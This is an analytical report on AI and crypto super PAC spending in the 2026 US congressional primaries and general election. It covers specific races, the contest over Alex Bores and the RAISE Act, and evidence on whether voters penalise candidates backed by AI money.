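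| North Carolina 1st, Republican | Laurie Buckhout | $509,067 for, from Leading the Future | Won by about 5 points |
| North Carolina 4th, Democratic | Valerie Foushee | $1.6 million for, from the Public First Action network | Won narrowly |
| Texas 35th, Republican | Carlos De La Cruz | $1.49 million for, from the Public First Action network | Won in a runoff |
| Texas 18th, Democratic | Christian Menefee | More than $1.5 million for, from Fairshake | Won in a runoff |
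| Illinois Senate, Democratic | Juliana Stratton | $10.3 million against, from Fairshake | Won by 7 points |
| Illinois 7th, Democratic | La Shawn Ford | $2.5 million against, from Fairshake | Won |
| Illinois 2nd, Democratic | Jesse Jackson Jr. | More than $1 million for, from Leading the Future | Lost |
| Illinois 8th, Democratic | Melissa Bean | More than $1 million for, from Leading the Future | Won |

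### Texas and North Carolina

On 3 March, Leading the Future's candidates, Gober, Steinmann and Buckhout, won all three Republican primaries in which it had spent $500,000 or more. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) described all three as likely to reach Congress because they were running in Republican seats.

Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* was more critical, accusing Leading the Future of "claiming sure-fire winners as its own". Trump had endorsed both Gober and Steinmann, and neither race was close. Each won more than half the vote in the primary, which is what Texas requires to avoid a runoff.

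That may be slightly unfair in Gober's case. Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of all the advertising supporting him, according to The Texas Tribune (2026), and the field for the open seat was crowded. Without that spending, he might have faced a runoff. The accusation fits Tom Sell's race better. Sell won 40% in the first round in Texas's 19th district, more than double the share of any rival. Leading the Future stayed out of that round, then spent $579,000 on the runoff, which Sell won.

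The Public First Action network took more risks, backing candidates in competitive races, where money is more likely to change the result. Foushee, a sitting member of Congress, barely won in North Carolina. The network's three candidates in Texas, the Republicans De La Cruz and Alexandra Mealer and the Democrat Colin Allred, all needed runoffs. They must have won them, because Bores was the only candidate backed by the network who had lost by July, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026).

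The network's policy gains are less clear. Allred wanted federal rules that would leave state laws in place, which is close to the network's position. Mealer told the Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform rules across the country and hoped to help write Trump's AI framework into law. The White House version of that framework would have Congress override state laws that "impose undue burdens", a kind of preemption the network opposes.

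Voters would have learned little about any of this from the advertisements. An ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior", and its only reference to technology was his support for investment in Texas to "defeat China". An ad for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

For the investigative group Bellingcat, Koltai (2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. In Utah, Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised Ben McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while its Republican arm praised Gober as a warrior for MAGA. The same donors paid for both ads. The Public First Action network also varied its message about Trump by audience in its ads for De La Cruz and Allred. None of these four ads mentioned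 AI.

Crypto's most valuable result in Texas came in Houston, where redistricting had set two sitting Democrats, Menefee and Al Green, against each other. Green sat on the House committee that handles financial legislation and had voted against both the GENIUS Act and the CLARITY Act. The advocacy group Stand With Crypto graded him F and Menefee A. Menefee's victory removed an experienced opponent of the industry from that committee. But Fairshake's $1.5 million may have made little difference, because Menefee had far more money than Green even without the super PAC's help, and at 37 he was campaigning against a 78-year-old on a promise of new energy.

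### Illinois

The two industries spent almost $20 million on the Illinois primaries of 17 March. Their biggest target was Stratton, the state's lieutenant governor, who was running for the Senate against US Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi and Robin Kelly. Krishnamoorthi had been the favourite throughout and raised about $30 million. Besides the $10.3 million spent against Stratton, a Fairshake affiliate spent $307,000 supporting her two rivals, according to Heartland Signal (2026), though Brown puts that support in the millions.

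Stratton attacked Krishnamoorthi over his backing from the crypto industry. Illinois Senator Tammy Duckworth, who had endorsed Stratton, warned that the seat could go to "someone who is deeply compromised". Stratton won 40% to 33%. DL News' *Crypto loses Illinois Senate vote* called the result the first setback of 2026 for politicians who support crypto.

Krishnamoorthi spent $21.8 million on advertising, compared with $12.4 million from Stratton and a super PAC supporting her, according to Axios' *In 2026, money doesn't always matter* (2026). Those figures appear to leave out Fairshake's ads, which would make the imbalance even larger. Krishnamoorthi, the favourite, lost despite $10.3 million of attacks on Stratton, and the criticism of crypto may have helped her. But Governor J.B. Pritzker also supported Stratton and spent millions of his own money on her behalf.

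Bigger budgets also failed in other Senate primaries. In Michigan, Haley Stevens and her allies outspent Abdul El-Sayed's side on television and radio by nearly ten to one, and she lost by a point. In Minnesota, Angie Craig's side outspent Peggy Flanagan's by about four to one, and Craig lost by 20 points. Axios found the same pattern in the three most competitive Republican Senate primaries. These losses probably had a broader cause than dislike of crypto, so Stratton's win on its own is weak evidence that voters were punishing the industry.

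The House results were mixed. Ford, a state representative who had supported rules for both AI and crypto, won even though Fairshake and at least four other groups had spent against him or for his opponents. In the 2nd district, Fairshake spent more than $800,000 against Robert Peters, another supporter of crypto regulation, who lost to Donna Miller. Leading the Future's candidate there, former congressman Jackson, also lost, but he had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013, which was hard to overcome with advertising.

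Brown reports that the Public First Action network spent about $1 million against Jackson. Citation Needed records no spending by that network against any Democrat, so the money may have gone to promoting one of his rivals.

Bean's win in the 8th district, a competitive primary for a safe seat, came closest to a clear success for Leading the Future in Illinois. But a group aligned with the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC had spent $9.8 million on two Illinois candidates, Bean and Laura Fine, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Leading the Future's spending of about $1 million was probably a small part of the outside help Bean received.

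The industries' ads in Illinois mostly promised resistance to Trump and support for liberal policies. NBC News reported that the ads for Jackson and Bean praised their votes for the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. Brown found that the spending still drew criticism during the campaign. Even when an ad doesn't mention AI or crypto, an opponent or a reporter can tell voters who paid for it, especially in a Senate race, which gets far more coverage than most House primaries.

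### Alex Bores and the RAISE Act

New York's 12th district covers the Upper East Side, the Upper West Side and midtown Manhattan. It is one of the wealthiest and most Democratic districts in the country, so the Democratic primary on 23 June would in effect choose the successor to the retiring Representative Jerry Nadler.

One of the candidates, Alex Bores, a former computer engineer, had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York State Assembly. The law requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against "catastrophic" risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as AI causing a nuclear meltdown or engineering a new virus, according to Newsday. Leading the Future opposed Bores's original bill. It supported the final version after Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties, which brought the bill closer to a California law.

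The network therefore spent about $8 million to defeat Bores, who wrote a law it had accepted. CNBC attributes the spending largely to his push for the stricter version. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who runs a technology trade group, saw it as a warning to other politicians. He told Rogelberg (2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*) that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input could expect to become a target.

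The choice of district supports Kovacevich's explanation. Micah Lasher, Bores's main rival and a fellow member of the Assembly, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Defeating Bores was therefore unlikely to give the industry a friendlier representative, but it could deter legislators in states such as Ohio or Colorado from writing similar bills.

By early March Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million against Bores, and the Public First Action network had spent about $600,000 for him. Both sides had polls to show that they were succeeding. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race* published them:

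| Candidate | Public First Action poll | Leading the Future poll | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% |
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | 35% |
| Jack Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 10.8% |
| George Conway | 13% | 13% | 6.1% |

Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, already had Lasher well ahead. The last column shows the results with 85% of the vote counted, from the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

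Leading the Future criticised Bores for having worked at Palantir, although Palantir's co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's own donors. Bores replied that he had left over the company's work on immigration enforcement. His supporters' ads used the industry's spending against him as a reason to vote for him. In one, the narrator said that "right-wing billionaires think they can buy this congressional seat", accused them of paying for hate and immigration raids, and said they were targeting Bores because he had stood up to them before.

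As more money arrived to help Bores, his rivals could use the same argument against him. Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, told him at a debate, "You're in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic." Leading the Future said that Anthropic and its investors were trying to buy the seat for him. By June, more AI money was being spent for Bores than against him, so a voter who disliked all AI money had no obvious reason to prefer him.

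Published totals for the contest differ because they cover different groups. Most include about $8 million spent against Bores. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports roughly $13 million spent in his favour by the Public First Action network alone. Together, these sums roughly match the $21.3 million that Sledge reports for the two main networks. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, had spent nearly $2 million more by the eve of the vote. That brings the support for Bores to about $15 million. Rogelberg's figure for support is $19 million because it includes every super PAC that favours AI safeguards, so her total for both sides is $27 million.

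Lasher had no large AI backer. Nadler, his former employer, had endorsed him, as had Hochul and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. A super PAC that Bloomberg supported spent about $10 million on Lasher's behalf, more than Leading the Future spent attacking Bores. The markets had favoured Lasher since March.

### A win, a draw or a backlash?

Lasher beat Bores by about four points. NOTUS counted the result as one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election and a disappointment for the Public First Action network. By the simplest test this is right, because Leading the Future set out to keep Bores out of Congress and he lost.

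Rogelberg's article treats Lasher's win more as a defeat for both networks. Leading the Future had failed to keep a supporter of AI regulation out of the seat, and Kovacevich thought the Public First Action network had wanted to boast that it had elected a champion of the cause. In his victory speech, Lasher told both big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Before the vote, Brad Carson of the Public First Action network had praised Lasher's record on AI and said, "We win either way."

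Bores's allies argued that the attack had backfired. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. "The backlash from their push elevated Bores to within a few thousand votes" of the seat, he said. Calvin also noticed that Leading the Future did not celebrate. When asked about Bores's defeat, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who wanted a national framework. Before the vote, Michigan Public had reported that the ads, mailers and texts seemed mainly to have raised Bores's profile in a crowded field.

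The polls give this theory less support than Calvin suggests. Between Leading the Future's March poll and the primary, Bores gained 24 points, but Lasher gained 33. In the Public First Action poll, Bores gained 15 and Lasher 20. Many voters were undecided in March, and most of them settled on one of two candidates, as often happens when a crowded race narrows. Bores also had at least $13 million of friendly advertising, which would raise most candidates' support with or without a backlash. The attack may well have helped him by attracting that money, but the votes can't show how many people chose Bores because they resented Leading the Future.

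It is easier to show that the attack drew attention to AI regulation. An assemblyman's reporting law would not normally make a House primary national news. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). He told supporters on primary night that the donors had "set out to make people afraid to stand up to them" but had instead learned how ready people were to push back (WYSU, 2026).

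Whether other politicians will be afraid depends on whether they expect to be defended as Bores was. Opponents spent $8 million attacking him, but his defenders spent more than twice as much. A state legislator who could rely on the same help might find the prospect of such a fight tolerable, or even attractive. But Kovacevich thought another battle like this one was unlikely, and a legislator who expected to be attacked without that help would have good reason to be careful.

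Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah legislature, had kept promoting an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state Senate, and won on the same day that Bores lost. His victory shows that a Republican can campaign against the industry and win, but he did not face anything like the advertising that Bores did.

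### The whole primary season

The two main AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, according to Sledge, and 42% of it went on the contest over Bores. In Citation Needed's figures from early July, that race accounted for about a third of Leading the Future's total spending and more than three-fifths of the Public First Action network's.

Crypto super PACs spent at least $77 million on the primaries, by White's figures. PaidForPolitics' *2026 races* (2026) puts all outside spending in House and Senate primaries at $777.4 million. The crypto groups and the two AI networks together accounted for roughly a sixth of that total.

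By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, Jackson had lost and two were still waiting for theirs, according to CNBC. The group's candidates had therefore won 96% of the completed contests. The Public First Action network had won 10 of its 11 races (91%). Fairshake later claimed victory in 86 of the 93 races it had entered by November (92%). That rate was similar to 2024, when 53 of the 58 candidates that crypto super PACs spent on reached Congress.

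These rates are very weak evidence of the money's effect. Suppose a group supports 20 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning without its help, and five who each have a 50% chance. If its ads change nobody's vote, it will still win an average of 21.5 of the 25 races, or 86%. If the ads raise the chances of the five candidates in close races to 70%, which would be a large effect, the average rises by only one win, to 90%. The group's total would typically vary by more than that from one election year to the next through luck alone.

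A group can therefore build an impressive record by backing candidates who are already likely to win, and both industries had ways to identify them. Kovacevich pointed out that AI super PACs usually support incumbents, who seldom lose. In Republican primaries, Trump's endorsement also helped identify likely winners. Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million in April to three candidates in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa, and Trump had already endorsed two of them, according to Fox News. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) found that the network was doing better in Republican primaries than in Democratic ones. Republican voters may have minded the industry's money less, but the network may also have had more likely winners to back in Republican primaries.

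White separated the crypto groups' safe bets from the rest:

| Crypto super PACs in the primaries | Races won | Total spent | Average per race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourites who won | 49 | $28.1 million | About $0.6 million |
| Competitive races and underdogs | 11 of 17 | About $48.5 million | About $2.9 million |

The industry won 60 of 66 races (91%) across both rows, but only 11 of 17 (65%) in the competitive row. If each competitive race had been a coin toss, the industry would have won 11 or more about one time in six, so that record could easily be luck. It may be slightly more impressive than the coin-toss comparison suggests, because some of the candidates the industry backed in those races were underdogs.

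The same adjustment weakens Fairshake's record more when the primaries and general election are counted together. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than expected from coin tosses.

White reports a similar split for the AI super PACs over the whole campaign. Like the crypto groups, they won all their safe races, but most of the two industries' money in competitive races backed losers. In the primaries alone, too few of Leading the Future's races were close for a percentage to mean much. In its better-known Democratic races, it backed Bean, who won, and Jackson, who lost, and opposed Bores, who lost. In New York, the Bloomberg-backed super PAC spent more on Lasher than Leading the Future spent against Bores, and Bean probably also had more help from the AIPAC-aligned group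 than from Leading the Future.

Donors may not mind that most of their candidates would have won anyway. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune. A new member who already agrees with the industry does not need persuading, though Roberts added that newcomers may have little influence over what Congress passes. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center thought the spending could also deter other members, who "may be afraid of making them angry". A long list of winners is useful as a deterrent even if the super PACs did little to help them win, provided that politicians don't look closely at why those candidates won.

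## Do voters punish candidates backed by an industry they distrust?

A candidate loses a vote over distrust of an industry only if five things are true. The voter must have heard of the group spending the money, know which industry is behind it and know which candidate it supports. The voter must also care enough to reconsider, and be willing to switch even if that means voting against their own party. Nearly half the country can therefore be uneasy about AI while candidates backed by AI money lose few votes over it.

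### An illustration

Only one number in this example is real, the 9% of adults who told Public First they had heard of Leading the Future. Suppose a third of them know which local candidate the network supports, and a fifth of those switch to someone else. The candidate loses 0.6 percentage points:

0.09 × 1/3 × 1/5 = 0.006

Now suppose a rival's advertisements tell half the electorate who is helping the candidate, and a fifth of those voters switch. The loss is 10 points:

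0.5 × 1/5 = 0.1

A fifth is a high share to assume, because some of the people who learn about the money were never going to vote for the candidate. A candidate who started with half the vote would lose 10 points only if two in five of the supporters who heard about the money left. That could happen in a primary, where voters can usually choose another candidate with similar views, but in a general election the main alternative belongs to the other party. If party loyalty stops nine in ten of the people who would otherwise switch, the share who switch falls from a fifth to a fiftieth.

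| Invented race | Voters who know about the backing | Share of them who switch | Cost to the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, no publicity about the money | 3% | 1 in 5 | 0.6 points |
| Primary, a rival's ads tell half the voters | 50% | 1 in 5 | 10 points |
| General election, the same ads | 50% | 1 in 50 | 1 point |

Suppose the super PAC's advertising also wins the candidate 2 points. In the primary, the candidate would still come out ahead until a tenth of voters knew who paid for it. In the general election, the backlash would only cancel the gain even if every voter knew. An opponent therefore has a much better chance of making the money hurt the candidate in a primary, but has to spend enough to tell voters about it.

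### Who paid for the ad?

A super PAC's name seldom helps voters with the first two steps. *Reading the Fine Print*, an article on campaign finance disclosure, argues that little-known groups choose their names strategically, to lend credibility to less popular interests. Many of the names, such as "Californians Against Higher Taxes", sound like grassroots campaigns. The ads are not much more informative. By August 2026, researchers had collected more than 175 ads paid for with AI money in federal and state races, and most of them did not raise AI as an issue, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

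Being unknown may even help a group. Deborah Brooks and Michael Murov tested ads for an imaginary race on a large sample of American adults and found that attacks from unknown independent groups worked better, on balance, than attacks from candidates, as Washington Monthly (2012) reported. Part of the reason is that a candidate who runs a nasty ad can annoy viewers, who have nobody on the ballot to blame when an unknown group runs it.

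In *Examining the Effect of Disclaimer Options on the Effectiveness of Group Advertising*, Dowling, Fowler and colleagues (2016) tested whether naming the donors removes that advantage. They paid 2,020 people 40 cents each to read about an imaginary state senate race. Participants rated both candidates on a five-point scale before and after watching a professionally made ad attacking the incumbent. Only the notice at the end of the ad varied. One version said the incumbent's opponent had paid for it, and another named an invented group. A third added that the group did not disclose its donors. A fourth listed top donors, including an individual who gave $3 million and a company that gave $1.1 million. Some participants saw no notice.

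Erickson's rating fell by more than a point in every version, and only 16% of participants said afterwards that they would vote for him. He kept more support when the notice listed the donors than when it said the group kept them secret. However, the differences between listing the donors and showing either the ordinary notice or no notice could have been due to chance. At best, naming the donors weakened the attack, but it did not make the ad backfire on the side that paid for it.

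Three of the same researchers had found a clearer effect in 2015. An unknown group's attack ad was more effective than a candidate's own, but naming the group's donors removed that advantage, whether the donors were large or small. Viewers may have been reacting more to the reminder that someone was behind the ad than to who it was.

Where people learn about the money also seems to matter. *Does It Matter Who's Behind the Curtain?* (2013), by Conor Dowling and Amber Wichowsky, tested different amounts and formats of information about an ad's backers. Raw Story (2013) reports that the ad became less persuasive when participants read a news article saying that the group kept its donors secret, and that this weakened the ad more than learning who the top donors were. In 2016, the same admission in the ad's own notice had almost no effect. Dowling and colleagues suspect that it was too subtle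 for most viewers. If so, reporters and rival candidates pose a greater risk to AI super PACs than the notices in their own ads.

The finding about secrecy could also hurt the campaign for stricter AI rules, because most of the money in the Public First Action network's super PACs has no named source. A rival could attack a candidate for accepting help from secret donors and never mention the donors' views on AI.

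Participants in these experiments gave their opinions immediately after watching the ad, and real voters might have forgotten it by election day. Participants had no existing opinion of "Telanova Technologies", so the 2016 experiment tested the effect of naming rich donors in general, not donors from an industry that people already distrusted. It also tested only an attack ad. Most of Leading the Future's spending promoted candidates, and voters who resent the sponsor of a supportive ad can punish the candidate it promotes, so a backlash might be stronger in those races than the research suggests.

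### Connecting the money to the candidate

Opponents can tell voters about industry backing that a candidate's supporters leave out of their ads. In South Carolina's Senate race, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads calling the Republican incumbent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline". Graham had received $4.5 million in support from groups that favour the AI industry, more than three times as much as any other candidate, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). The nickname linked her to data centres, which many voters already disliked, and they could understand it without having heard of Leading the Future or knowing what a super PAC was.

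According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the ads also connected the industry to household budgets by presenting Graham as more concerned with President Trump's data centre than with the cost of living. That is a cleverer attack than naming the donors, because voters don't have to care more about AI than about prices for it to work. Andrews won, but Republicans lost across the country that year, so her victory alone isn't enough to tell how much the nickname helped.

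Opponents also have to tell voters about the industry's backing before the election. A group with an unfamiliar name can run ads supporting a candidate for weeks before anyone explains who funds it. But the unfamiliar names can also attract attention themselves. Semafor reported that confusion about newly created committees was giving progressive candidates in Democratic primaries a chance to "generate a speedy backlash". Voters in those races were angry about AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group, whose network had started using less recognisable committees.

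### Caring enough to switch

Polls taken around the November election seem to contradict each other on how much AI mattered. In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (Gage, 2026, *The AI Factions*). Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) reported that a majority had called data centres a top issue. But Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said at an event that AI came last, at 1%, when his firm looked at what had driven people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

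Both figures can be right, because a voter can call prices, immigration, corruption and data centres all major factors but name only one as the main reason for their choice. The 56% probably includes many people who disliked data centres but were already going to vote for the candidate who opposed them. It may also include some who wanted more data centres built. Neither question measured how many people would have voted differently if AI had not been an issue, which is the number needed to judge the size of a backlash. That share is presumably between 1% and 56%, and in a general election it is probably much closer to 1%.

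Blue Rose Research (2026) ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance early in the year, but its importance had risen more than any other issue's over the previous year. Attacks on the AI industry's campaign money were therefore likely to work better in November than in the March primaries.

Dislike of the industry can be widespread without deciding votes. Buchanan said that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Americans have complained about insurers and drug companies for decades, and politicians who accept their support still win. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the same event that voters felt "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than being angry about any one thing AI was doing. A candidate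 can appeal to that feeling, but it gives voters only a vague reason to reject an opponent over a particular donor.

### Party loyalty

Information about a campaign's money affects voters' choices much less once they know more about the candidates. In one experiment, 390 American adults chose between imaginary candidates for governor. Half saw only how each campaign had raised its money, and they tended to avoid candidates with a high average donation or with one donor who supplied most of the funds. The other half also saw each candidate's party, ideology and experience. For them, nearly all the effects of the financial details were too small to distinguish from zero, while whether a candidate belonged to their own party had a large effect.

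One financial detail kept some of its influence. Participants preferred candidates who raised most of their money within the state, even when they knew the candidates' parties, although the effect shrank to about a third of its original size. Leading the Future's main donors are Californian technology executives and investors, so in most states a rival might do better to complain about outsiders than about AI. (The participants leaned Democratic, and the experiment concerned donations to a campaign, which are not the same as a super PAC's independent advertising.)

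A primary is closer to what the first half of the participants saw. The candidates share a party and often most of their views, so voters have less to weigh against the information about money. But primary voters also know about endorsements, experience and personal reputation.

### The October poll on AI money

Guardrails Action, a group that campaigns to hold AI companies accountable, published a survey in October 2026 that appears to show a much larger penalty. It covered more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, all states with close Senate races. Three quarters said they would be less likely to vote for a candidate if they learned the candidate had accepted a donation from an AI super PAC (Landymore, 2026, *AI Billionaires Are Flooding Money Into Politics to Influence Elections*). One in four said they would cross party lines for a candidate who firmly opposed AI companies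 and data centre construction.

The finding that drew the headlines was that AI super PACs had proved "more toxic with voters" than AIPAC, the crypto industry or Wall Street, as Charles Blaettler told *Inc*. Blaettler is the political director of Guardrails Alliance, the allied super PAC that spends against candidates the AI industry supports. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported on 7 October that the super PAC was about to spend $1.2 million attacking such candidates. The next day, Common Dreams put the comparison with AIPAC in the headline of *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026). The sponsors had an obvious interest in persuading candidates that AI money was dangerous to accept, which doesn't make the answers false but is a reason to examine the questions closely.

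As Landymore describes it, the poll question asked about a donation, but super PACs may not donate to candidates. "Accepted a donation" suggests a deal between the candidate and the super PAC, and probably sounds worse than advertising the candidate had no part in. A candidate accused of accepting a super PAC's donation could truthfully say they had accepted nothing.

"Less likely" is also an easy answer to give. It covers voters who would abandon the candidate, voters who would feel slightly worse but vote the same way, and people who would never have voted for the candidate. And when a question supplies only one unflattering fact, respondents have no other information to weigh against it.

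The result on switching parties is too large to take literally. If only one candidate in a tied race took a strong stance against AI companies, and a quarter of the other candidate's voters switched, the result would be 62.5% to 37.5%. Candidates could then easily turn close Senate races into landslides, and every candidate behind in the polls would already have taken such a stance. The question was also about a candidate's policies, so it doesn't measure how many votes candidates lose because the AI industry backs them.

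The comparison with AIPAC depends heavily on who was surveyed. AIPAC's support is most controversial among Democrats, but the survey covered likely voters in general, many of them Republicans with a more favourable view of Israel. Both parties have voters who are wary of AI. AI money could therefore easily rate worse than AIPAC's across a whole state, even if AIPAC's would hurt a candidate more in a Democratic primary. The description "more toxic" also leaves out the size of the difference.

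Politico's April matchups were a better test in one respect, because respondents had to choose between two candidates. But a preference for strict AI rules could explain the whole result.

Both surveys skipped the first three steps by telling every respondent who was behind the candidate. Suppose the October figure is entirely accurate for people who know about the money. If only 3% of voters know, as in the first row of the table above, then three quarters of them, or about 2% of the electorate, would be affected, and they would only be "less likely" to support the candidate. A rival who informs half the electorate could raise that share to nearly 38%. The surveys are therefore more useful as a guide to what an opponent's attack might achieve than as a measure of how much super PAC support was already hurting candidates.

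A better experiment would describe two candidates, including their parties and their positions on prices, immigration and AI, and mention the super PAC's backing to a randomly chosen half of the respondents. The difference between the two halves' answers would show how much the information changed the vote. To estimate the votes lost in a real race, researchers would have to multiply that difference by the share of voters who had heard about the super PAC's money.

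### AIPAC as a comparison

AIPAC is an example of a backer whose support became a burden. Before the Michigan Senate primary in August, a survey of 500 likely Democratic voters found that 49% had an unfavourable opinion of the group and 12% a favourable one, according to JTA (2026), a Jewish news agency. So at least 61% had an opinion of it, far more than the 9% of adults who had heard of Leading the Future. Two news outlets that often criticise Israel commissioned another Michigan poll, in which 64% of likely Democratic primary voters said AIPAC's support would make them less likely to back a Senate candidate.

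Haley Stevens, whom AIPAC supported, lost that primary to Abdul El-Sayed, who had made the support an issue. Semafor had described it as somewhat of a burden on her campaign, and Michigan Public (2026) interpreted El-Sayed's victory as a sign of growing hostility towards both AIPAC and money in politics. But Stevens lost by only a point. Many of the 64% had probably never intended to vote for her, and others may have voted for her despite AIPAC. Her side also had far more advertising, which could have offset part of the damage. JTA reported that AIPAC was not Michigan voters' top issue, but in a race that close, a lesser issue could still have decided the result.

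A poll of voters in several competitive Democratic primaries shows how much the size of the penalty depends on the strength of the wording. Common Dreams reported that 48% agreed they "could never support" a congressional candidate funded by AIPAC or the wider pro-Israel lobby, but only 28% felt that way strongly. Those 28% seem more likely to act on their answer. If feelings about AI money follow the same pattern, far fewer than the three quarters in the October poll would agree with a more strongly worded question.

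AI super PACs may never face the same conditions. The war in Gaza had divided Democrats over what many of them considered a matter of life and death, and Michigan has the country's largest Arab American population, as Fortune (2026) noted. Candidates could also mention AIPAC in a speech without explaining what it was. But AIPAC's example does show that a backlash can overcome a large advantage in money, at least in a primary. It also shows that hostility can spread to groups with a weak connection to the original target. A liberal group in Philadelphia that had received help from AIPAC's network just once found that the association made it harder to help its own candidate.

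### The case that the money still works

Even an unpopular industry can gain from advertising if voters like what the ads say. In Montana, a super PAC backed by OpenAI's co-founder spent $877,000 on ads for a Republican House primary candidate, who won by 30 points. "I got crushed," said the loser, Al Olszewski, adding that no grassroots campaign could compete with that much money, according to News Times (2026). The ads alone can't explain such a large margin, but the result shows that a candidate can get a lot of help from AI donors without visible harm in a primary.

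Research offers some evidence that the industry's advertising could work, mostly in primaries. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined the results of 49 field experiments, many of them on personal contact such as door-to-door canvassing. Their best estimate was that campaign contact and advertising had no effect on the average voter's choice in a general election. They did find effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels. But in 2022, John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw compared places that received different amounts of television advertising between 2000 and 2018, and found that it affected results at every level, with much larger effects in lesser-known races than in presidential ones.

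A backlash is therefore possible under the same conditions that make advertising effective. In a primary for an open House seat, many voters know little about the candidates, so a friendly ad can win their support, but they can turn away again if they learn who paid for it. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether a rival has the money and motive to tell voters who funded the ad. Both effects are usually small in a general election.

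The money can also influence lawmakers without swaying voters. Campaign Legal Center argues that a super PAC's spending can determine whether a new member supports a bill that the PAC's corporate backers oppose. This influence is hard to prove for any particular bill, but it doesn't depend on voters noticing the spending. Candidates know who paid for the ads that helped them, but voters who never find out can't punish them for it.

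The industry's opponents are trying to influence politicians too. "Our goal is to make AI money politically toxic," Guardrails Alliance said in a statement after the election, quoted by Gage. If candidates believe that three quarters of voters would hold the money against them, some may protect themselves by asking AI donors to stay away or by promising stricter rules. The October poll could then reduce the industry's influence even if it greatly exaggerated how many voters would switch.

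## How did the super PACs and their opponents change tactics before November?

In July, Axios reported that Leading the Future had $31 million ready and that the AI groups' biggest spending might still lie ahead. But by 26 October, eight days before the election, Leading the Future's network had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. It had about $34 million in hand at its most recent report, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Matt Sledge's investigation for The Intercept. The Public First Action network had spent $1.1 million on the general election, all of it in late October. The two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries.

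### How Sledge defined a contested race

Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sledge matched the groups' FEC reports with independent ratings of how competitive each race was, including FiftyPlusOne's. A race counted as contested only if both parties had a real chance of winning in November, so a fierce primary in a safe seat did not count.

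The 5% sounds as if the groups sent nearly all their autumn money to safe seats, but the total also includes the primaries. By 26 October the two networks had spent about $59.2 million altogether, and 5% of that is roughly $3 million. Only $8.5 million of the total was for the general election, so about a third of their autumn money went to contested races:

$3.0 million / $8.5 million = 35%

A third is still low for groups that could choose any race in the country, since advertising can change who wins only in close races. Leading the Future's share was 31%, or about $2.3 million, all of it supporting Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina. If the raters had considered her seat safe for Republicans, the network's share would have been zero.

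Figures for direct spending also leave out gifts to other committees. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Public First Action network gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, a California Democrat who has long campaigned for AI safety rules. That was more than twice what the network had spent directly on the general election by 26 October. Wiener was running in San Francisco, where Republicans have no real chance, so counting the gift would not have raised the share for contested races.

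Both networks' totals for the whole campaign come to about $64 million, which implies that they spent nearly $5 million after 26 October. Even so, about four-fifths of their money went to the primaries.

### Why did the AI groups hold back?

Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment, so the explanations come from outsiders and rivals. Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, a spokesperson for the Public First Action network, said, "Leading the Future is going dark. Its biggest backers are walking away." Rivera-Rodriguez said the network was still trying to support "strong advocates for AI regulation".

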